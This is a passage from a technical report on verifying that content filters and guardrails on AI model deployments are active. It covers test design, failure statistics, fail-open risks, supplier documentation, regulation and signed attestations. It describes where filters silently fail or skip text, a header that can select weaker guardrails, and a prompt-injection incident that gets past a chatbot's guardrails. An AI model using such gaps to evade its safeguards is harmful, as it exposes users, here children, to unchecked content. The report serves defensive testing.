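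API7.ai's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a test of this kind for the company's AISIX gateway. The developer adds "confidential-codename" to a Bedrock word filter and sends two requests through the gateway. A question about the weather should get an answer, and a request containing the codename should get status 422. The weather question is an important control because a broken gateway that rejected everything would also block the codename.

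Suppose the homework company uses AISIX in front of an OpenAI model on Azure, with the invented word on a blocklist in both layers. These are the expected results:

| Blocklists switched on | Response to a question containing the word |
|---|---|
| Gateway and Azure | Status 422 from the gateway |
| Azure only | Status 400 from Azure, naming the blocklist |
| Neither | An ordinary answer from the model |

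The last run confirms that the model itself doesn't refuse the word. If the second run also produces an ordinary answer, Azure's blocklist isn't active on that path, and the gateway has been making it look active.

Azure keeps separate blocklists for prompts and answers, so the engineer has to add the word to both. Microsoft warns that a new term can take about five minutes to take effect, so a test run sooner could wrongly suggest that the filter is missing.

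To test the answer filter, an engineer can ask the model to join "zorvin" and "tle" without a space. The input filter may block a question that contains the whole word before the model writes anything. The test is valid only if the model writes the joined word, which may be hard to confirm when the answer filter removes the answer. Running the same question with the answer filter off shows whether the model normally complies. The question is also a good test of streaming, because the word may be split between two pieces of the answer.

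A developer's post under Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* topic shows why safeguards need testing on both prompts and responses. The developer had added a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting to a blocklist because Azure's filter did not recognise it. Azure blocked the term in a question and named the list. But in January 2025, the model used the term in an answer, and Azure let it through with the message "The contents are not filtered". The answer also wrongly explained the term as clapping.

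That response contained both versions of the results field. The error was in "content_filter_result", and "content_filter_results" was empty. The post doesn't establish why the output filter failed, but the developer's test found a problem that a test of questions alone would have missed.

The engineer should also put the word in places other than the latest question:

- an earlier message in the conversation
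- a test web page that the search tool retrieves
- the input that the model writes for a tool

On Bedrock, a guardrail named in a Converse call doesn't check tool results or the inputs the model writes for tools, so the prediction for those items should be "not blocked". A table in AWS's guide lists system prompts as checked, but a later passage limits this to text the developer has tagged. Putting the word in an untagged system prompt would show which description fits the company's setup, at least for the word filter.

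Streaming on Bedrock needs a separate test. By default, Bedrock holds back pieces of the answer until the guardrail has checked them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Developers can choose a faster mode that sends the answer while the check runs in the background. In that mode, the trace might record a block after the student has read the word, so the tester also has to record what appeared on the student's screen.

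A blocked word shows that the blocklist ran, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers did. Bedrock's word filter can check text that another part of the same guardrail skips. In an AWS example, the word filter checks a sentence of background information, but the grounding check, which compares an answer with its sources, doesn't. The homework company could pass the invented-word test on every path with its violence classifier switched off.

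### Testing the classifiers

The best prompts for testing a classifier are ones that the filter flags but the model would answer. On Azure, a history question about a bloody battle might receive a low severity rating for violence. The default threshold lets it through, but the rating shows that the classifier ran. An engineer can then create a test guardrail that blocks low-severity violence and send the question again. If Azure blocks it, the classifier can act on that path, and a trained refusal can't explain the result.

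Azure lets a caller choose a guardrail for one request with a header called "x-policy-id", which overrides the guardrail on the deployment. This makes testing easier, but a forgotten header in old code could select a weaker guardrail. Azure returns an error if the header names a guardrail that doesn't exist, so an engineer can check whether a gateway passes the header on by sending a made-up name through it. A normal answer would mean that the gateway had probably dropped the header. The header doesn't work for requests with images, for which Azure uses the default guardrail.

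Before using an item on all the paths, the engineer should send it directly to the filter and confirm that the filter catches it. The vinegar question would be a poor item for Azure's filter, whose categories may not cover accidental poisoning. If it got through, the engineer couldn't tell whether the filter was off or was on but didn't cover the question.

Each test item needs a new conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove the offending message or clear the history after a Claude classifier refuses a request, because the refusals otherwise continue. A tester who sent five items in one conversation could get five refusals even though only the first item had triggered the classifier.

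Claude's classifiers are harder to test harmlessly because many of them detect serious cybersecurity or biology requests. The company shouldn't collect dangerous prompts for this purpose, partly because OpenAI, for instance, can cut off an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests. It's better to ask the supplier for a safe test item. If the supplier has none, the company should record that it hasn't tested the classifier.

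### How many requests to send

Suppose the homework helper uses two models, can stream its answers or send them whole, and has three endpoints, for typed questions, spoken questions and photos. The search tool can be on or off. The number of paths is:

2 models × 2 streaming modes × 3 endpoints × 2 tool settings = 24

Testing five items on each path takes 120 requests, which a script could send in minutes. The script should send them through the app's own servers. In the Foundry case, Klymok reported that the filter worked on the test screen but not through the agent.

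If a filter catches 90% of such items and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses all five while running is:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Five misses on one path are therefore strong evidence that the filter isn't active there, but a single miss is not. If the filter were active on all 24 paths, the company would expect about 12 misses among the 120 requests. There would also be a 19% chance that at least one path had three or more misses, so the engineer should send more items on such a path before reporting a fault.

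The 0.00001 figure depends on the five items differing in more than wording. If all five rephrase one question that the filter doesn't recognise, it could miss every one. Sending the same text five times is worse, because a classifier will often give it the same rating each time.

Extra settings multiply the number of paths. A second region would make 48 paths and 240 requests, which is still manageable. If the number grows much more, the company can test a smaller set of paths in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Six of the original 24 paths are enough. The smaller set would expose a filter that fails only for one model with streaming off, but it could miss one that fails only when the search tool is also on.

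A test of 120 requests is less useful for finding a filter that works most of the time. If the filter fails open on 0.5% of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure among n requests is:

P = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 120 requests, the chance of seeing a failure is only 45%. The company needs about 598 requests to raise it to 95%, and 14,352 to reach 95% on each of the 24 paths separately. The requests can be harmless on Azure, because the error object shows a failure whatever the text contains. On a service without such a signal, each request would have to contain something the filter should block.

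The formula assumes that failures are scattered evenly over time. Outages tend to cluster, so 598 requests sent during a quiet hour could all succeed even if every request fails that evening. Spreading the requests over several days, including the busy hours after school, would give a better estimate.

### What several filters add

Three independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful items together let through 0.1%. If two of the filters are absent, the remaining one lets through 10%. A team that believes it has all three could therefore underestimate the share of harmful items getting through by a factor of a hundred, even if every document about the remaining filter is accurate.

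But the 0.1% figure is probably too low even when all three filters are running, because filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same texts. Suppose 5% of harmful texts get past every filter, and each filter independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but the three together miss about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent filters.

The three filters may even be the same service. Microsoft builds its hosting platform's filter from Azure AI Content Safety. AISIX can call the same service from the gateway, as API7.ai's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes, and LangChain offers code that calls it from an agent framework. A homework company that installed all three would list three safeguards, but if they all used the same classifier and threshold on the same text, they would miss the same 10%, and one outage could disable them all.

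Using one service in several places can still help if it means more of the text is checked. For example, LangChain's code can check the inputs and results of tools, which the platform's filter may not check. Checking the same text three times does not add this benefit, and Microsoft estimates that each point at which a guardrail runs adds 50 to 100 milliseconds.

The company can measure how much the three filters' misses overlap by sending the same 200 harmful items to each filter separately. If each filter misses 10% and the misses are independent, all three should miss an average of 0.2 items in common. Ten shared misses would show that the filters often miss the same items. Llama Guard, or another filter from a different maker, may then add more protection than a third copy of the same filter.

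### Finding out when something changes

A test result is only good until the next change, and not every change is the company's own. A supplier may update a filter or a model without the company touching its code. The homework company has three ways to find out:

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests | Test requests, and time to keep the predictions current | Failures between tests, and paths nobody listed |
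| Live monitoring | Storage, and protection of students' data | Paths with no traffic, and filters that give no signal |
| Configuration scanning | Access to the settings in every account and region | Software faults, and requests that bypass the layer |

A configuration scan would have missed the LiteLLM fault that skipped a model's filter on non-streamed answers, because the filter was correctly attached. A scheduled test would have caught the fault if it included non-streamed answers. Live monitoring would have caught it if somebody compared the filters named in LiteLLM's response headers with the expected list.

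Scanning is better for finding gaps that no request has reached yet. Bedrock's account-wide enforcement covers one region at a time, as Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Enforced Guardrail Configuration* notes, so a scanner can list the uncovered regions before the homework company moves any traffic there. The scan has to check more than whether a guardrail exists, because AISIX can load one that has no attachment, the entry that specifies where it applies. A guardrail without an attachment inspects no traffic.

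Live monitoring is much better at finding occasional failures. If the homework helper gives 100,000 answers a day, it gives 598 in about nine minutes. At a failure rate of 0.5%, monitoring that reads Azure's error object would probably find an unfiltered answer in that time, without any test requests. Bedrock customers can use Amazon CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* recommends for this purpose.

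A fall in the number of blocked requests is weaker evidence, especially on a quiet path. Suppose a filter normally blocks one question in 500 and a path receives 500 questions a day. A working filter would still have a 37% chance of blocking nothing on a given day, and about a 5% chance of blocking nothing for three days in a row. Sending the invented word down each path every hour would reveal the problem sooner. This adds 576 requests a day for 24 paths, although it tests only the blocklists.

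Monitoring can also create a privacy problem. Bedrock's trace contains unmasked names and email addresses, and AWS tells customers not to log it alongside ordinary responses. If the homework company stored every trace to prove that its filter was hiding students' names, its logs would contain those names.

For this product, the company could sensibly monitor the response fields continuously, scan the configuration daily and run the full set of 120 requests weekly. It should also run the full set after any change to a model, gateway, framework, endpoint or filter. Each record should include the date, software versions, predictions and raw signals, so that engineers can later see what the test covered.

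### When to fail closed

Once the company knows how often a filter fails, it can estimate what failing open would cost. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 500 of the 100,000 answers each day would reach students unchecked. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a working filter catches 90% of those. Failing open would then expose students to:

500 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.45 extra harmful answers a day

That is about three harmful answers a week. Failing closed would prevent them but would withhold 500 answers a day, or roughly 1,100 for each harmful answer it stopped. This is probably not a good trade for an internal tool used by chemists, but it is for a homework helper used by thirteen-year-olds, because a withheld answer does a student little harm and a harmful one could injure somebody.

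If the app retries failed checks, failing closed blocks far fewer answers. When the second attempt also fails 0.5% of the time, only two or three answers a day remain unchecked. Retrying works for brief, unrelated faults, but during an outage the second attempt will probably fail too, and a backup filter from a different supplier would help more.

The filter may also fail more often on some texts than others. AISIX's sample settings give a Bedrock guardrail 2,000 milliseconds to respond. If long answers take longer to check, a filter that fails open would let them through unchecked more often than short ones. Harmful answers could then be more common among the 500 than the one in 1,000 assumed above, which is another reason for a children's product to fail closed.

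One product can fail closed for some features and open for others. Sending a message to a parent should wait for a completed check, since nobody can reliably take the message back. Fixed quiz questions that a teacher has already approved can stay available while the filter is down. When the app fails closed, it should still show the student a response. If a student writes about self-harm during an outage, for example, the app can withhold the model's answer and show a prewritten message with a helpline number.

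An engineer can test whether a path fails open or closed by making the filter unreachable in the test environment, for example by giving the gateway a wrong address for it, and then sending a harmless question. If the path fails closed, no answer from the model should appear. If an answer does appear, the path fails open, even if the configuration file specifies otherwise.

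## What suppliers document and who is responsible for what

To test a filter, the engineer at the homework company first has to predict what it will do, and most of those predictions come from the supplier's documentation. For each safeguard, the engineer needs to find six things there:

1. Default: whether the safeguard is on for a new customer, and at what threshold.
2. Scope: which models, endpoints and parts of a conversation it checks.
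3. Exemptions: what it skips within that scope.
4. Failure behaviour: whether requests go through when it breaks.
5. Change history: what changed, and on what date.
6. The customer's part: anything the customer has to switch on, write or check.

The table applies this list to four Microsoft pages: *Configure content filters* (written for the older Foundry portal), an overview of content filtering, an overview of guardrails and a list of default safety policies.

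| Page | Default | Scope | Exemptions | Failure behaviour | Change history | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering overview | No thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Configure content filters* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Guardrail overview | Name only | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Default safety policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part |

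Microsoft's content filtering overview covers failure best of the four, because it explains that the filter fails open and how to detect when this happens. But it gives no default threshold, so an engineer who reads only this page can't predict whether mildly violent text will get through. *Configure content filters* gives the threshold but doesn't cover filter outages.

Suppliers document some limits where few people would look. When an app uses the Chat Completions API, Azure checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's how-to guide for guardrails. Like some gateway filters, it may therefore miss a worrying question spread over two messages. This detail is in the guide's passage on formatting documents inside a prompt, and not on any of the four pages in the table.

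Microsoft's pages are also inconsistent about audio. Three of them exempt audio models "such as Whisper" from the filter, but the list of default policies exempts only Whisper and gives a medium threshold for audio models. A company that wants to use another audio model can't tell from these pages whether the default filter covers it, and would have to check a live response for severity ratings.

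None of the four pages lists what changed and when. Defaults change, as Gemini's did in 2024, and after an incident the engineer needs to know which default applied that day. Railway's dated changelog and LiteLLM's notes on which version introduced a feature are good examples of such records. If a supplier doesn't provide one, the homework company can save a dated copy of each page it relies on.

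### Microsoft's reversed severity labels

Microsoft's labels for its severity thresholds, mentioned earlier, are the wrong way round. On June 6, 2026, Microsoft's guardrail overview described the three thresholds like this:

| Threshold | Low-severity text | Medium-severity text | High-severity text | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | "Least restrictive" |
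| Medium | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | None |
| High | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | "Most restrictive" |

A week later, Microsoft's page on severity levels had the same labels.

An engineer who suspected a mistake and checked the documentation could easily become more convinced of the wrong answer. In its how-to guide, Microsoft was still telling customers on June 15 to "Start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher severity thresholds. The troubleshooting advice in the overview gave "High blocking" as an example of a setting that is too restrictive. The label and both pieces of advice suggest High for a children's app, and only the description of what each threshold flags points to Low.

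Choosing High would leave students with less protection than keeping the default, Medium. The default blocks text that Microsoft rates as medium severity for self-harm, which includes advice on how to do it, while High lets that text through. If the engineer later tried to relax the filter by moving from High to Medium, it would block more messages. The engineer might then notice the mistake, unless they put the rise down to more students using the app.

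Microsoft has the order right elsewhere. *Configure content filters* calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the "Strictest filtering configuration". In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners make the filter stricter by raising it to "Highest blocking". The confusion may arise because "high" can describe either how much a filter blocks or how severe a text has to be before the filter blocks it. Someone who learned the portal's wording and then set a severity level of "High" through the API could get the weakest of the three filters.

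It isn't clear whether Microsoft has corrected the labels since June, but the engineer can check the company's own filter with a low-severity question, like the one about a bloody battle. Another, suggested in Microsoft's exercise, is "What should I do if I cut myself?" The model answers this under the default filter, but the strictest filter may block it, even when a student needs the answer after an accident with a kitchen knife.

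### Responsibility tables

Responsibility tables come from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each control part of the system. Amazon's version makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes buildings and hardware, and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes the customer's data and access settings. A customer who leaves a storage bucket open to the public is therefore responsible for the exposure.

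The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer who rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) is responsible for almost everything that runs on them. The provider takes on more of the work with a managed platform (platform as a service) and most of it with a finished application (software as a service).

Microsoft applies the same three types of service to AI and divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application, and people's use of it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft adds that an AI provider may offer some controls as options for the customer to configure. A table of responsibilities can easily mislead readers about these controls, because the provider has built them but the customer still has to switch them on.

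Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its Copilots, which leave them little of the work. For customers who build on its platform, Microsoft names a built-in safety system for the Azure OpenAI Service but does not name one for Claude.

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, divides the work more finely in its framework of May 2026. It uses five layers and eight roles, including one for companies that supply data and one for those that provide agent frameworks. Its tables mark one party as accountable for each component, which normally means that it answers for the result. A responsible party does the work, and others support it or have no part. Three rows concern the safeguards in a product like the homework helper:

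| Component | Model provider | Cloud platform | Agent framework provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Not involved |

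CoSAI's row on content filtering could itself create a false belief. It makes the model provider accountable and gives the application developer a supporting role, but elsewhere CoSAI lists output filtering among the application developer's duties. An engineer who relied on the row might wait for Anthropic to provide a filter for Claude on Foundry, even though Microsoft told customers in June 2026 to set one up themselves.

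CoSAI's summary of duties by type of service has a similar fault. For rented infrastructure, it marks all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" to mean that the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates them, so one filter can't be both. The appendix is clearer, and makes the customer responsible for guardrails and monitoring when the customer runs a model on rented machines.

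The framework is more convincing when CoSAI works through an incident. In its example, a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database:

- The model provider answers for the model's weakness and for documenting it.
- The cloud platform answers for keeping customers' systems apart.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails and for what the chatbot could reach.
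- The organisation using the chatbot answers for having classified the data.

With an agreed table of responsibilities, people at least know whom to call. CoSAI expects that without such a division each company would blame the next, much as the people Widder and Nafus interviewed left problems to somebody else.

### A duty assigned and a duty performed

A table can be correct and complete even if nobody does the work it assigns. The homework company could list a named engineer in the table as responsible for its gateway filter and never switch the filter on. CoSAI acknowledges this limit. Its framework covers who is accountable and what evidence demonstrates that accountability "has been assigned", but leaves penalties to laws and contracts.

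CoSAI does ask for some evidence that safeguards work, in the form of regular tests that show whether a safeguard worked on the day it was tested. It says organisations that use agents under human supervision should test every quarter whether a person can override the agents. For more autonomous agents, it says they should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment.

CoSAI asks for less on content filters. It lists guardrail configurations among the key evidence for the platform layer, but leaves them out of the minimum that a customer should get from a cloud provider. A provider can meet that minimum with a SOC 2 Type II auditor's report, a summary of penetration tests and its commitments on responding to incidents, none of which has to show that any customer's filter is on.

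In a SOC 2 report, an auditor examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The report also lists "complementary user entity controls", which the supplier, when designing the service, assumed its customers would operate. A common example is removing the accounts of employees who leave.

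The auditor doesn't check whether customers operate the controls on that list, so a supplier can have a clean report even if a customer operates none of them. Still, the list tells customers in one place what the supplier relies on them to do. SOC 2 has no category for harmful content, and a typical list covers accounts and keys. AI suppliers could write a similar list for their filters. Microsoft's would include assigning a guardrail to each hosted agent and checking every response for the error that means the filter didn't run.

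The homework company can make its own table more useful by adding a column for evidence:

| Duty | Owner | Latest evidence that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Run the default filter on an OpenAI model | Microsoft | Severity ratings in today's responses |
| Withhold the answer if that filter fails | App team | Last week's test with a copy of the error response |
| Check web pages from the search tool | Nobody yet | None |

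An empty cell in the last column is a reason to treat the safeguard as inactive. Updating the column by hand is tedious, but machine-readable versions could fill in part of it automatically.

### How much developers disclose

Two research projects measure how much AI companies make public. The latest AI Agent Index covers products available at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all. They used public sources, had a colleague review every entry and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded at all, and the developers of four agents sent substantive comments.

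Eight of the 45 items concern safety and evaluation. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All | 135 of 240 | 56% |

Across the whole index, 227 of the 1,350 entries were empty. If the researchers counted gaps the same way throughout, only 92 (about 8%) of the other 1,110 entries were empty. The companies were far more willing to describe what their agents do than how they make those agents safe.

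Disclosure was weakest for business platforms, where customers assemble their own agents and have the greatest need to know what is built in. According to Staufer and colleagues, these platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. HubSpot, a typical example, names the protective software in front of its Breeze agents and the firm that tested them by trying to break in, but doesn't publish the test's method or results. Disclosure varied widely, from Claude Code, which had information for all eight safety items, to Manus and Moonshot AI, which had it for one.

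The other project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores the companies that make the models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, but some of that drop reflects revised indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

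Neither index shows which safeguards are active, because an undocumented safeguard may still exist and a full entry means only that the company has described something. Microsoft's severity labels would also count as disclosure. The indexes are better evidence of how often developers who look for this information will fail to find it.

### What EU law requires suppliers to tell

The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties legally binding. It uses "provider" for a company that puts an AI system or model on the market and "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system. If a school used the homework helper, it would be the deployer, the homework company would be the provider of the system, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be the provider of the model inside it.

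| Article | Who must inform whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system → deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and human oversight |
| 25 | Supplier of a component → provider of a high-risk system | Information, technical access and help, set out in a written agreement |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model → companies building on it | Up-to-date documentation of the model's capabilities and limits |

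Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This is the article most likely to help the homework company, but the Act's list of minimum contents for the documentation mainly covers the model: its intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input formats, training data and the tools needed to integrate it. The list doesn't include a content filter's default setting or what happens when a filter fails. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

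Articles 13 and 25 would be more useful. A filter that fails open is arguably a foreseeable risk that the instructions required by Article 13 should mention, and a written agreement under Article 25 could require a gateway vendor to disclose it. But most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which in education include those that decide on admissions or evaluate what students have learned. A helper that only answers questions probably isn't high-risk, though it may be if it marks work for a school. Article 25 also exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the supplier of a gateway like LiteLLM's open-source version could be exempt.

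The Act originally applied both articles to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies planning around these dates should check the Act's current consolidated text.

### Who should have to act

The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) argues that model suppliers should make their customers use a content filter, a question that none of these articles settles. The think tank reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. All six offered safety tools to companies that build on their models, and at least three offered them free, but none had the comprehensive requirements that the think tank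 had called for six months earlier.

Its main argument is that safety tools "only work when turned on". Customers in a hurry to launch may never turn them on, and the people who use the product have no say in that decision. The think tank wants suppliers to require the tools and turn them on by default. It also wants suppliers to put instructions for complying with usage policies in the quick-start guides that developers read first, instead of scattering them across help forums and legal pages.

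Suppliers reply that the company building the product knows its users and what they need. Anthropic calls safety a shared responsibility, and Google said it dropped its default filters to let customers choose. The argument is strong for the homework helper, because a model supplier can't tell whether the person asking about bleach is a thirteen-year-old or a chemistry teacher.

Some of the think tank's own proposals depend on that knowledge. Its examples of safety tools include replacing free text with menus and limiting the sources a product can draw from. A supplier could require such measures, but only the homework company can decide which menus would suit its students or which websites the search tool may use.

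However, a company can know its users without knowing what its supplier has switched on. The homework company knows that its students are thirteen but may still believe that Anthropic moderates their questions. The supplier has the stronger duty to inform, because it knows the state of its own filters and can easily publish it. Responsibility for testing falls more on the homework company, since no other party can follow a request through every layer.

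A legal or contractual requirement to have a filter wouldn't remove the need for either. Few customers can switch off Azure's filter for OpenAI models, but it lets content through unfiltered when it fails, and it might miss the vinegar question even when it is running. People could become less careful if they took the requirement as proof that a filter was active.

When Snapchat used OpenAI's technology for its My AI chatbot, users' reports of bad answers went to Snapchat, not OpenAI. The Center for American Progress wants reports to go to both companies, because a business that breaks its supplier's rules has no incentive to pass complaints on. If a button had sent parents' complaints about the Kumma bear to OpenAI as well as the toy's maker, the problem might have come to light sooner. Such a button would also send children's conversations to another company, so it would need to let parents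 see and shorten what they were sending.

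## Machine-readable attestations passed between components

The homework company has to update the evidence column of its responsibility table by hand. Software could fill in much of it if each component issued an attestation, a signed report on its own safeguards that the next component could check. For example, the hosting platform could report that its filter had run, the gateway could add a report on its own filter, and the app could read both before showing the student an answer.

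### Three strengths of claim

A component can make a weak or a strong claim about the same filter.

The weakest kind of attestation is a statement of how a control is configured, such as "the filter is on and blocks text of medium severity or above". Even if the configuration is described correctly, the filter may not have worked on a particular request. For instance, Azure's filter can time out and let the text through.

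For each request, the component records which text it checked and what the filter decided, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. Azure and Bedrock already return filter results with each response, but the results are unsigned, so a gateway in between could alter them unnoticed.

A signature shows who made a record, but the record may still be false. In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) notes that the software reporting an action is usually the software whose reliability is in question. A faulty gateway could sign "filter ran" for every request, including requests that were never filtered.

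The strongest attestations are backed by hardware. As a program loads, a protected part of the machine computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint. The receiving component can then tell which program ran without relying on a statement from the company that ran it.

| Claim | What the app learns | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of configuration | How the supplier says it has set the filter | The filter may not have run on this request |
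| Signed record | What the signer says happened to this text | The signer's software may be faulty or dishonest |
| Hardware-backed evidence | Which code ran | The code may be a poor filter |

Most of the mistaken beliefs described so far came from honest errors, and signed records would expose many of those errors without special hardware. For example, LiteLLM skipped some filters on non-streamed answers. If the filter's own code had produced the records, they would have been missing from the first such answer, whereas records the gateway produced from its configuration file would have falsely stated that the filters had run.

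### Declarations in OSCAL

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of file formats for describing security controls. In slides on systems that depend on other systems, NIST lists what a supplier's system must communicate to a customer's, including the controls the customer can inherit and the duties left to the customer. NIST says the customer's security plan should then identify what the customer inherits and which of those duties it has addressed.

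If Microsoft published such a file for Foundry, the file could list the default filter on OpenAI models as something customers inherit, and assigning a guardrail to each hosted agent as something they must do themselves. Software could compare this file with the homework company's plan and report every duty the plan omits. The engineer would no longer have to piece the duties together from several pages of documentation.

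NIST's OSCAL has an element for exporting a customer's responsibilities from a system's security plan. It also has a separate format for describing a single product, which NIST's *Component Definition Model v1.0.5 XML Format Index* calls a component definition. A feature request by iMichaela, *Support for exporting customer responsibility data in a Component Definition instance*, asked for a way to export these responsibilities from component definitions too. Its example was a MongoDB database that offers encryption, but the customer must enable it. The request was still open in a copy from May 2025.

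OSCAL was designed for more than security, and *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) includes safety among its uses, though the example is workplace safety regulation. AI suppliers would still need a shared catalogue that defined terms such as "output filter", or two companies could use the same entry for different things. An OSCAL file also can't prevent false entries, since the homework company could mark a duty as done when nobody had done it.

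### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two most common formats, and both can now describe AI models and datasets, according to Friedman and Leiserson (2026) in *Driving AI Transparency*.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. Its "security controls" entry can include input filters, output filters and protection against prompt injection. Another entry describes how data flows between components, including the external services the system calls. The homework company could record there that search results reach the model without passing through the gateway.

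The list also has entries for the author's signature and the date of the last update. But a bill of materials signed on Monday still has a valid signature on Tuesday, even if a colleague has since switched off the filter.

Friedman and Leiserson call the security controls entry "open-ended" and think it may need considerable standardisation before organisations can use it consistently. One supplier might write only "output filter" while another gives the threshold, exemptions and failure behaviour. The developer's post *Minimum Elements* makes a first attempt to fit such information into CycloneDX and puts guardrails under external references of type "other". Software could find the link, but a person would have to read the documentation.

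The G7 group also considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but left it out. The group may add more entries later, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the document is expected to change as AI develops.

### Why tool annotations are weaker

Under the Model Context Protocol, the annotations that servers attach to their tools are also declarations, but hosts can't verify them. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells developers never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

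Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, questioned the idea during the original review. He thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered what a host could do with an untrusted label. The protocol's maintainers now distinguish between a hint, which can be useful even if some servers get it wrong, and a contract, which is useful only if it is true. They want contracts enforced elsewhere, such as in the software that authorises or runs the tool.

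A claim that a filter has checked some search results is a contract in this sense. If the claim is false, the homework helper will pass unchecked web pages to the model. In March 2026, the maintainers were forming a group to consider, among other things, whether to attach annotations to individual tool responses. Such an annotation could cover a single request, but the host would still need a way to verify it.

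### Signed records

in-toto is an open-source framework that records the steps in building software. An in-toto statement identifies a file or other object by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the object changes. The statement then gives a type of claim and the claim itself, and its author signs the whole thing. One existing type covers test results. The homework company's test script could therefore sign a statement that a particular version of the app had passed the 120-request test.

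The same structure could cover a single answer to a student. The statement would contain the answer's hash and the filter's verdict, but suppliers would first have to agree on how to express that verdict.

Several recent proposals do something similar for the actions of AI agents. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires a signed receipt for every action, whether allowed or denied. The receipt records the action, the people and programs behind it, the policy that applied, the decision and the outcome. These receipts would help the homework company distinguish a day when its filter had nothing to block from a day when the filter had stopped running.

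A receipt also has to describe the settings that applied when the system made its decision. *CATP* (2026) copies the policy's fingerprint from the entry the system made at that time, and never recalculates it from the current policy file. Otherwise, if the homework company tightened its filter on Tuesday, a receipt issued that day for Monday's answer could describe Tuesday's settings. CATP also holds back an action if it can't save the audit entry.

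Anyone relying on an attestation needs to know which parts of it are signed. The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) list how many results a tool returned, but the signature covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Anyone relying on the count has to confirm it from the output. The same secret key is also used to sign and check the receipts. This is fine within a company, but a customer who could check a supplier's receipts could also forge them.

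Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) found that in most existing projects the signing key belongs to the agent or the company running it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a second signature from the service that enforces the policy. Figuera instead proposes that the outside service receiving an agent's call sign the receipt, so that neither the agent nor the company running it can forge it.

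If the search provider signed a receipt for each of the homework helper's searches, the company would have independent evidence of each one. But the provider couldn't confirm that a filter had checked the results, because the filter runs after the results leave the provider. Figuera's method is therefore better suited to recording an agent's actions than the safeguards that checked them.

### Remote attestation

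Remote attestation lets one computer check what another is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a general design for it, which is also known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, published the design as information for designers and not as a formal standard. It has three main roles:

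- The attester produces evidence about itself. In the homework helper, this could be the gateway vendor's server.
- The verifier compares the evidence with known good values. The company or an auditor could run a verifier that holds the fingerprints of approved gateway releases.
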